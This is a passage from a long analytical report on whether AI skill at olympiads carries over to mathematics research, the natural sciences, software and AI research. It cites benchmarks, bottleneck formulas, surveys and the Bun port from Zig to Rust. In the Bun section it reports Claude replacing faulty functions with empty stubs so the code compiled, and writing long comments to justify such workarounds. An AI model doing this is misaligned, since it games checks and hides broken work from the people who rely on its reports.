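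The Riemann proof gives both sides some support. The medallists were right that a correct answer can now come without an explanation, which rarely happened when people had to find the proofs. But the proof also contains ideas that mathematicians want to understand, and AI is helping them to shorten and explain it. A textbook account depends on people continuing that work after the announcement, even though someone else already has the fame.

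### Altman's forecast and the link to the contests

In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems able to "figure out novel insights". In mathematics, he was right. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as a novel insight under almost any definition, and Claude's chain of theta lifts contributed an idea as well as settling the question. Altman's bet earlier in June 2025, on small discoveries in limited cases, was much too modest.

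People played a large part in some of these results. An expert led Claude to the right setting for the Riemann proof, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents used a strategy that people had developed. The insights are also all mathematical. The Navier–Stokes theorem, for example, is about a set of equations and doesn't settle any question about water that experiments had left open.

The systems behind these results are closely related to the ones that won contests. In July 2026 OpenAI won a contest in Tokyo with a model comparable to GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra followed, and the model that solved Navier–Stokes, in training since 28 August, was stronger still. The link is looser at Anthropic, which has mostly stayed out of official contests, though its Claude Fable 5 got full marks on the 2026 IMO problems in a private test by Deedy Das. None of these results came from a specialised olympiad program like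 AlphaProof. Critics had thought that contest wins by such programs would show nothing about science.

This resemblance doesn't show that practice on contest problems produced the research skill. The newer models also gained from more computing power and more training on other material, and in the experiments with smaller models, mathematical training carried over unevenly to other tasks. The methods have clearly carried over, though. OpenAI's agents ran many attempts in parallel, kept the promising parts and used Lean for the final check, much as the olympiad systems had, but with a budget of millions of dollars instead of a few thousand.

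## Whether the skill carries over to the natural sciences

A computer can check a formal proof in hours, but to check a claim about a cell or a crystal, someone has to grow the cell or make the crystal, and the result may still be ambiguous. AI's success in mathematics therefore doesn't settle the second prediction for biology, chemistry, medicine and physics.

### The case for faster discovery

Scientists do much of their work by reasoning, as when they read earlier papers, choose a hypothesis, design an experiment and interpret the results. AI has improved very quickly at reasoning that people or computers can check. In the spring of 2025, language models scored almost no points on the harder USAMO problems, and by November 2026 Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If science consists largely of such reasoning, AI should speed it up.

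Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest version of this argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. It would do a biologist's whole job, from analysing data to inventing methods and planning experiments for robots or human assistants to carry out.

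Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are tools for observing or changing living things, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than random search. Biologists could have made some of them much sooner. For example, they had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, which is part of the immune system in bacteria, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used as a general tool for editing genes. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

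He concludes from this that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He describes the achievement as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", according to Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. In 2026 Sam Altman predicted decades of progress in theoretical physics within a couple of years.

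### Questions that nobody has asked

On a second reading, much of Amodei's essay struck Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face as wishful thinking. In *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf writes that he was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but a mediocre researcher as a doctoral student. He could invent only minor variations on what was already in books, and he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks AI companies are building the same kind of student. According to Fortune (2025), he compares asking a truly original scientific question to inventing the game of Go, which he considers harder than mastering it.

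Wolf also uses CRISPR as an example, and he and Amodei agree that slow experiments didn't cause the 25-year delay. Amodei thinks more intelligence would have shortened it. Wolf thinks somebody had to ask whether a well-known immune system might have another use, and that a model trained to give the expected answer wouldn't generate that question.

Part of Wolf's case is now out of date. He wrote in 2025 that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. A year later, OpenAI's model did so when it disproved the unit distance conjecture. Because most experts had believed the conjecture, the result also weakens his claim that models can't go against what they have read. But Erdős, not the model, had posed the question, and Wolf had said in advance that even a very elegant proof wouldn't be the kind of breakthrough he meant.

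### Slow experiments, missing data and too many papers

Amodei himself lists several limits. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, so an experiment on them may take months however clever its designer is. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and superintelligence might not help much except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can. Laws, regulators and people's habits also slow progress, and nothing can get around the laws of physics.

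He expects intelligence to get around many of these limits in time, for example by replacing animal experiments with better tests on cells. Clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI may speed up the wrong part of science. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they collect, stayed constant or slowed. They compare the push to produce more research to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue. In their view, progress is held up by scientists' limited attention. Scientists can't read everything, so they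 stick to papers that are already famous and miss unusual ideas.

They also expect more errors. Before generative AI, researchers had already found mistakes in the use of machine learning in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. And they worry that accurate predictions can lead scientists to keep using a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well, because they could add another small circle to the model whenever an observation didn't fit. The theory that replaced theirs was no more accurate, but it was simpler.

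This argument's measurements of progress are weaker than its account of the mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that every measure of progress has flaws, and that a popular one, based on citations, classes AlphaFold as not disruptive. But some newer evidence is consistent with their essay. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes research by James Evans and his co-authors, who found that scientists who use AI write more papers, get more citations and win promotion sooner, but that their work covers a narrower range of questions. These are correlations, and they may arise because ambitious people in fashionable fields adopted AI first.

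### The bottleneck formula

The effect of slow experiments on a project is easy to calculate. If reasoning takes up a fraction f of the project's time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Under Amdahl's law in computer science, the gain from speeding up one part of a project is limited by the time the other parts take. Suppose reasoning takes 30% of a project's time and experiments take the other 70%. If reasoning becomes 100 times faster, it takes only 0.3% of the original total, so the whole project takes 70.3% as long as before and is about 1.4 times faster. Infinitely fast reasoning would give hardly any more, because the experiments would still take 70% of the original time.

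How much AI could speed up research depends heavily on the field. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that intelligence and routine mathematical labour make up 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. He warns that the shares may change once AI passes some threshold of ability.

The formula assumes that a laboratory keeps spending its money as before. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, lets it move money from work that AI has made cheap to work that is still expensive. A laboratory that no longer needs to pay for much data analysis can buy a second microscope and run two experiments side by side. If f is now the share of spending, and bottlenecks are about as strong as Jones finds in a typical field, his formula becomes

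1 / ((1 − f) + f/√s)².

If f is 30% and s is 100, this gives (0.7 + 0.03)⁻², or about 1.9. The table compares the two formulas, with reasoning 100 times as productive in every row.

| Share of the project that is reasoning | Speed-up with fixed spending | Speed-up when money can move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 27.7 |

In Jones's model, the share of research tasks AI can take over matters more than how well it does them. In his main example, infinitely capable machines that take over a quarter of human researchers' tasks speed up progress by at most a factor of four. If they take over 90% of the tasks, the limit is a factor of 225. Both limits are generous because they also assume that microscopes and other equipment are infinitely productive.

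Jones, an economist, would need a lifetime to invert the matrix for one large regression by hand, for example, while his computer does it in a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy has not improved by anything close to that factor.

The best reply to all this arithmetic is that better reasoning may also reduce the number of experiments. If a project needs only 1/k as many, the speed-up becomes

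1 / (f/s + (1 − f)/k).

With f at 30% and s at 100 again, halving the experiments gives a speed-up of 2.8, and cutting them to a tenth gives 13.7. So the modest figure of 1.4 comes almost entirely from assuming the amount of laboratory work stays the same.

Suppose one of 100 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and a chemist tests them one at a time in random order. She needs about 50 tests on average. If a model can always place the right compound among its first ten suggestions, she needs five or six. But the model can do this only if existing data contain some clue about which compounds work. Without one, its ranking is no better than a random order.

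The formulas also leave out the time before a project begins. Biologists took 25 years to think of using CRISPR to edit genes. If the laboratory work had then taken, say, three more years, the wait for the idea would account for 25 of the 28 years, or 89%. Amodei's factor of ten is plausible even with slow experiments if AI can come up with such ideas, but if Wolf is right that it can't, the formulas are reasonably accurate.

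### Physics, chemistry and biology olympiads

AI now does about as well on the theory exams of natural science olympiads as it does in mathematics. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 13 recent competitions in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered the longer questions one part at a time, with their earlier answers still in view. In a comparison of four models on four exams, every model scored higher on every exam this way than when it answered all the parts at once.

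The table shows the best AI scores on three international theory papers.

| Theory paper | Maximum | Gold cutoff | Best human | Best AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics 2025 | 30 | 23.4 | 29.2 | 29.45 |
| Chemistry 2025 | 60 | 36.6 | 57.1 | 48.95 |
| Biology 2023 | 453 | 354.7 | 395.4 | 431 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got all three of these scores. On the 2026 physics paper, six models scored 29.75 out of 30.

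Another model marked the physics and chemistry answers. Zhao and colleagues first had olympiad medallists mark answers by five older models, and the automatic marker's totals came within one point of the medallists' totals. A bigger worry is that the exam questions may have been in the models' training data, since most of the models came out after most of the exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is the least likely to be affected, because Google released the model in June 2025, a few weeks before that year's exams. It scored 24.1 in physics and 36.7 in chemistry, barely above the gold cutoffs.

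Chemistry was hardest for the models because they had to keep track of exact three-dimensional structures. They earned 78.4% of the marks in physical chemistry but only 34.7% in stereochemistry, the study of how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space. In one question, Gemini 3.5 Flash fluently described the right type of reaction but attached groups of atoms in the wrong places, so it got none of the 19 marks for the affected parts.

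In biology, models scored 91.4% on biochemistry but only 64.3% on interpreting experimental data. One question described how an alga grew and changed when researchers withheld different nutrients, and asked whether each of five statements about the results was true. Six leading models averaged 2.83 out of 5. If each statement is worth one point, random guessing would average 2.5. Interpreting data is closer to a scientist's daily work than recalling biochemistry, so the total score understates how much this weakness matters.

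ScienceArena also covers only the theory exams. Laboratory work is worth 40% of the marks at the actual physics and chemistry olympiads. A model without a body can't do that part, which is roughly what the bottleneck formula would lead us to expect.

### FrontierScience

OpenAI's *FrontierScience* benchmark (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes both contest questions and research tasks. Forty-two former olympiad medallists and coaches wrote new questions with short answers. Another 45 scientists wrote research tasks like those in their own work, each of which should take at least three to five hours. The public version has 100 olympiad questions and 60 research tasks.

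One sample question asks where a small object can stay at rest relative to two bodies that orbit each other, on the far side of the heavier one. This place is a Lagrange point, and its distance from the bodies' centre of mass is about R(1 + 5α/12), where R is the distance between the bodies and α is the lighter one's small fraction of the total mass. The formula is standard, so a model could get full credit by remembering it.

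The research tasks need longer answers. One task is to find the frequencies of certain waves in a magnetised plasma whose electrons are hotter in one direction than another. GPT-5 marks each answer using a scheme that gives points for individual steps, such as keeping only the first two terms of an infinite sum. An answer succeeds if it earns at least seven points out of ten.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got the best score on the olympiad questions, 77%, and tied with the older GPT-5 for the best score on the research tasks, 25%. With less thinking time, GPT-5.2 scored 67.5% on the olympiad questions and 18% on the research tasks.

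The drop from 77% to 25% doesn't measure how much skill is lost between contests and research, because the two percentages aren't comparable. A research answer that earns six points out of ten counts as a complete failure. The scientists also discarded or rewrote tasks on which OpenAI's own models did well. No human experts took the test, so nobody knows what a good chemist would score on a task outside their own speciality.

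The 25% figure is also a year old, and a rise as steep as the one on FrontierMath wouldn't be surprising. Such a rise would still be little evidence that AI can choose a research direction or work in a laboratory, since every task comes with a clear question and needs only a written answer.

### Theoretical physics

In February 2026, physicists from the Institute for Advanced Study, Vanderbilt, Cambridge and Harvard reported a result they had obtained partly with GPT-5.2. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. Physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate the probability of each outcome of a particle collision. According to cpwalker in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, GPT-5.2 found a pattern in amplitudes that physicists had studied for 40 years. The physicists had worked out the simplest cases by hand, and the model proposed a formula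 for the general case.

A formula like this follows from a theory that physicists already accept, so other physicists can confirm it by calculation, without an accelerator. That makes it good evidence that mathematical skill carries over to theoretical physics, but it isn't evidence about experimental science.

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist who has worked extensively with Claude, had a more mixed experience. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how he stopped struggling to make Claude solve his problems and let it look for ones that suited it. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations occur in many sciences, and Claude found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but uninteresting, so Schwartz worked with experts in each field to find questions that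 mattered to them.

His experience supports both sides of the argument about questions. Claude connected distant fields, which Wolf thought language models had not done. But it couldn't tell which connections anybody would care about, and that judgement is a large part of what Wolf means by asking a good question.

Among the natural sciences, Altman's forecast is most likely to come true in theoretical physics, because much of the work is mathematics. Whether it does will depend on what he counts as progress. AI may well solve decades' worth of equations in two years, but physicists need data to find out which of several theories describes the real world, and Amodei says they lack it.

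### Results from the laboratory

AlphaFold is still the best-known example of AI sparing scientists experiments. To find a protein's shape, a biologist may have to grow crystals of it and study them with X-rays, which can take years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's sequence of building blocks. Hassabis got his billion years by multiplying roughly 200 million predicted structures by the five or so years a doctoral student might spend on one. No student would ever have worked on most of those structures, so the figure greatly exaggerates the time saved. But the predictions are useful, and other scientists have tested them many times. For example, the organisers of a contest for such programs compared AlphaFold's predictions with structures that laboratories had found but not yet published.

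AlphaFold isn't evidence that skill at contests carries over to scientific discovery, because it isn't a reasoning model. Its developers built it for one task and trained it on protein structures that experimenters had spent decades collecting. GNoME, a Google DeepMind program for finding new crystals, is also a specialized program and not a reasoning model. In 2023 it predicted about 380,000 stable new crystals, 736 of which other laboratories had independently made.

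Chemistry also shows how hard laboratory results can be to check. In the same year, researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none was new, whereas a proof checker would have immediately rejected a similar mistake in a formal proof.

In medicine, the company Insilico used AI to choose a protein to target in a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks the protein. People made and tested the drug. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial has to confirm the benefit. Insilico designed the drug before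 reasoning models existed, so it is another success for specialised programs.

Google's "AI co-scientist", from February 2025, is more relevant because it uses a general language model, Gemini. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria in shells like those of viruses. They had spent about ten years finding out how the same piece gets into many different species. Before publishing the answer, they asked the AI the same question. Within two days, its top suggestion was the correct answer, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses and each kind of tail fits different bacteria.

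The experiments came first here, so the AI's answer was right but didn't add to what the group knew. The AI also had a strong hint, because it had access to the group's 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The researchers had chosen the question as well. Still, if they had asked it ten years earlier with equally good hints, they might have skipped many experiments that led nowhere. Savings of that kind would change the calculation of how much bottlenecks slow discovery.

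Apart from the gluon formula, these successes came either from specialised programs or from an AI that reached an answer after people had. The standard set for the second prediction requires a general model to supply the decisive idea and an experiment to confirm it afterwards. The natural sciences offer much weaker evidence of this than mathematics does.

### Where the time goes

Surveys of working scientists show that AI has made it easier to come up with ideas but not to run the experiments that test them, so testing is becoming the bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied 15 million conversations with Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom used AI every day. The scientists said AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. Someone who works 45 hours a week could therefore do the same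 work in 38, about 1.2 times as fast. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to check AI's output.

OpenAI's researchers found a similar imbalance among 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT for science (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026, *Science at the Frontier*). Scientists looking for a new direction often asked the AI what to investigate. Once they were developing a particular question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or judge it. So AI already plays some part in choosing questions, although a person decides which suggestions to pursue. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but scientists who sign up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers are probably more optimistic than others.

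Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), the report also includes a survey of 528 researchers. Those surveyed considered generating ideas and collecting data the most important parts of research, but used Claude little for either. They used it mostly to analyse data and to write.

In the report's economic model, today's AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every step that isn't physical, output in those fields could rise 15 to 16 times. The report presents these numbers as scenarios that depend on its assumptions, not as forecasts. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Amodei is most hopeful about biology, but researchers at his company expect physical work to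 slow progress there.

### A Nobel-level discovery by 2030

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public in August 2026, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), another Korean summary. The two groups had similar views of what AI can already do, so they disagree mainly about how fast it will improve.

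Anthropic's staff know more about the models than most people do, but they have a financial and personal interest in the models' success, and few of them are likely to know as much about running a laboratory. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI in mathematics, which is a reason to take the 91% seriously. But those forecasts were about problems whose answers a computer or a few experts could check, and a discovery in medicine has to pass slower tests.

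AI may be capable of prize-winning science long before it wins a prize. If an AI had a prize-winning idea in 2030, it could be years before anybody tested it, and the Nobel committees might then take decades to recognise it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis by Matt Clancy in which the share of prize-winning discoveries published within the previous 20 years fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. At the 2015 rate, a prize-winning discovery that AI makes in 2030 would have about an even chance of still waiting for its prize in 2050.

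## Whether the skill carries over to useful software and AI research

Programmers can run a new program within seconds of writing it, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow. So if contest skill is useful anywhere outside mathematics, it should be useful in software. It should also be useful in AI research, where most experiments are programs. Success in AI research could speed up work in other fields too, because an AI that finds better ways to train AI would help build more capable successors.

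### What a contest problem leaves out

An IOI task states exactly what the program will receive, what it must print and how long it may run. A solution is often shorter than a hundred lines. The judges' tests score it almost immediately, and nobody uses it after the contest. OpenAI's system beat every human finalist at this kind of work when it won both AtCoder finals in July 2026.

Paid programming tasks are usually vaguer than contest problems. A programmer building a returns page for an online shop has to find out who pays the postage, whether sale items can be returned and what happens if the customer has moved abroad. The new code has to work with hundreds of thousands of lines that other people wrote, including the stock and payment systems. Nobody can test whether the page is right until somebody has decided what it should do. Some mistakes cause no problems for years. For example,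 code that treats every price as being in pounds will work until the shop starts selling in euros.

Contest training helps with part of this work, as o3 was far better than o1 at repairing real software. But like contest problems, those repairs came with tests for whether the program worked.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The largest well-documented job that AI agents did in 2026 was translating Bun from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, in which programmers free memory by hand. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because some code freed memory too early, twice or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

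In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust. He would never have approved the project, because they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features during that year. With an early version of Claude Fable 5, he finished the translation in 11 days in May. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents a line.

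Sumner began by talking to Claude for three hours about how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that the new code freed memory that another part of the system was still using.

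None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner's program divided among the copies. Bun's own tests then found more faults. When the full set of tests first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 did.

Sumner had to step in several times. Copies of Claude sharing a folder overwrote each other's work. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones, so the code compiled but those functions did nothing. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same kind of reward hacking in a contest program. Claude also wrote long comments to justify such workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification.

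The job suited AI because Bun already had an unusually thorough set of tests. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version exactly as they had on the Zig one. The old program also served as a complete specification, since the new one only had to behave the same way. This made the port like a contest problem thousands of times longer than usual. It shows that AI can now handle a very large program, but it doesn't show that AI can decide what a program should do.

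Even these tests missed 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Bun's Zig code, for example, a check called "assert" ran in every version of the program. The Rust equivalent, debug_assert, does not run in the version that users receive, and neither does any code inside it. One of these checks also added a file to a list Bun's development server needed, so the server worked in the programmers' version but broke in the users' version.

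Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the result. But other people can examine the program. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison found evidence of this in his own copy. In a test where Bun built the same project 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609.

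### More code, few more releases

Most programming jobs have no such tests, and two large studies in 2026 measured what AI does to output in more ordinary conditions.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. It counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, and found that the number per developer had doubled since early 2025. AI's share of pull requests rose to about 90%, the level that Amodei had predicted for code in general, though this was one company and it took longer than he expected.

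At the level of AI use in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold and later reversals of changes rose 1.4-fold, so reversals per pull request fell by about 22%.

This is encouraging but incomplete, because reversals reflect only the mistakes that somebody notices and undoes. People also checked less carefully. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The company also began letting AI review and approve some changes. A fault that causes no trouble for years, like the shop's assumption about pounds, wouldn't show up in any of these numbers yet. An order to double output may also have led developers to split the same work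 into smaller pull requests.

Developers elsewhere are adapting in similar ways. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers in the study used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and only 1% had no experience of AI review.

The other study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), looked at later steps between writing code and getting it to users. It combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI tools. It used a matched event study, which pairs each person who adopts a tool with a similar person who hasn't and compares how their output changes around the date of adoption. This method removes changes that affect everyone, such as a busy season, but it can't fully rule out the possibility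 that people adopt a tool just as they start an ambitious project.

Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by a cumulative 140% once developers also had agents they could direct, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. The gain shrank at each later stage of software development.

| Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer at one company | About 100% more | He and colleagues |
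| Coding activity on GitHub | Up to 180% more | Demirer and colleagues |
| Projects | 50% more | Demirer and colleagues |
| Releases | 30% more | Demirer and colleagues |
| Total use of apps in four app stores | No increase | Demirer and colleagues |

The two studies are consistent because pull requests come early in this process, well before a release. A team that doubles the number of changes it accepts must still decide what belongs in a new version, test it with customers and write the instructions before releasing it.

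Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Economists often describe this with a formula in which, if the two kinds of work matter equally,

output = (½ × a⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where a is the work AI does and h is the work people do, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If a rises by 180%, to 2.8, and h stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Unlimited AI work would raise it to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% increase in releases, and the limit is the same kind that slow experiments put on laboratory science.

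The flat use of apps is weaker evidence against AI, because people have limited time for their phones and even excellent new apps may mostly take users from old ones. According to MIT Sloan, downloads and user reviews didn't rise in line with releases either. None of these measures count a program that a shopkeeper made for her own use, or one that a company uses internally. But they do show that more code doesn't reliably mean more useful software.

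### Research with a score

Much AI research looks like a programming contest. A researcher changes a training program, trains a small model and checks whether one number has improved. Enthusiasts hold a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed standard as fast as possible. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, warns against drawing strong conclusions from these records, because they include only the ideas that worked and a trick that helps a small model may fail in one with 100 billion parameters.

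Testing an idea in AI research at full scale can take months and a lot of hardware, so researchers have to judge from small trials which ideas are worth testing at that scale.

In July METR (2026) described how agents beat people at research problems when both have small budgets but fall behind when both have large ones. METR calls the budget at which they perform equally well the agent's "expenditure horizon". With a few hundred dollars, for example, an agent might try dozens of settings before a person had finished reading the code. With enough money for months of work, the person might learn from early failures and find a better approach while the agent kept trying small variations. If agents stayed ahead at every budget, across the whole range of problems that AI companies work on, AI research would count as automated under many of those companies' own definitions.

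In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it might fail completely. The first goal is hard to score because there is no agreed standard for an intern's work. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof, which is far beyond an intern's ability, but the work was in mathematics, not AI research, and people directed the agents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two months after the intern's target date, Pachocki was still saying that a burst of AI-assisted advances in training methods could come as early as 2027.

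In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to determine how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to combine it.

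Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since late 2025, and many people credit the company's use of coding agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the user nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, so their later acceleration may be the same benefit of reinforcement learning, a year later. If coding agents had caused a general acceleration in late 2025, OpenAI's models should have sped up a second time, but they didn't on the index he used.

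### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Progress in OpenAI's models did speed up on a different measure, pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss on text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token that came next. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is 0.34. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

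Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted trend lines for METR to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year in the first period (e^0.022 ≈ 1.022) and 17% a year in the second (e^0.156 ≈ 1.169). Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the second rate could be anywhere from four to ten times the first, depending on how one draws the lines.

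In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that ordinary causes explain most of the jump, rather than AI discovering better ways of training AI. OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models. Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving its training problems also let OpenAI use computing power that had built up in the meantime.

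A backlog like this can produce a sharp bend even if discovery never speeds up. For example, researchers might find improvements each year that would lower the loss by 0.05, but their company can't use any of them for two years. If the company then uses the whole backlog and all the new improvements over the next eight months, the loss falls by 0.133 in that time. That is a rate of 0.2 a year, four times the rate of discovery.

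The measurements may also exaggerate the bend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and may not have corrected for this. If the new method cuts a file into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicts the whole file equally well will have a higher loss per token, say 0.33 instead of 0.30. That difference would hide a year and a half of progress at the old pace and make the early trend look too flat. OpenAI also admits that its sample is small, and because the sample is all code, a company could lower the loss by training on more code, without a better method.

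The bend does not appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, or in METR's own index. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long chain of reasoning, according to Techkoll, so test scores can rise while the loss stays the same. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, as Lorica points out, but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and gives the same reason for not relying on loss alone. Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's.

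Mowshowitz found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. So OpenAI's climb from the bottom of the Codeforces ratings to the gold medals of 2025 came mostly from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, with very little from better pretraining. The Navier–Stokes result came after the loss had started to fall quickly, so getting from contests to famous open problems probably took both kinds of progress.

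The backlog seems to be the best explanation for most of the fall in loss. Pachocki knows more than any outsider about how OpenAI made these gains, and he expects the burst of AI-assisted discoveries to come later. If the backlog is the main cause, the loss should fall more slowly in 2027 as the backlog runs out. If AI is making the discoveries, the fall should continue or steepen as the models improve.

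### 2027 or 2050

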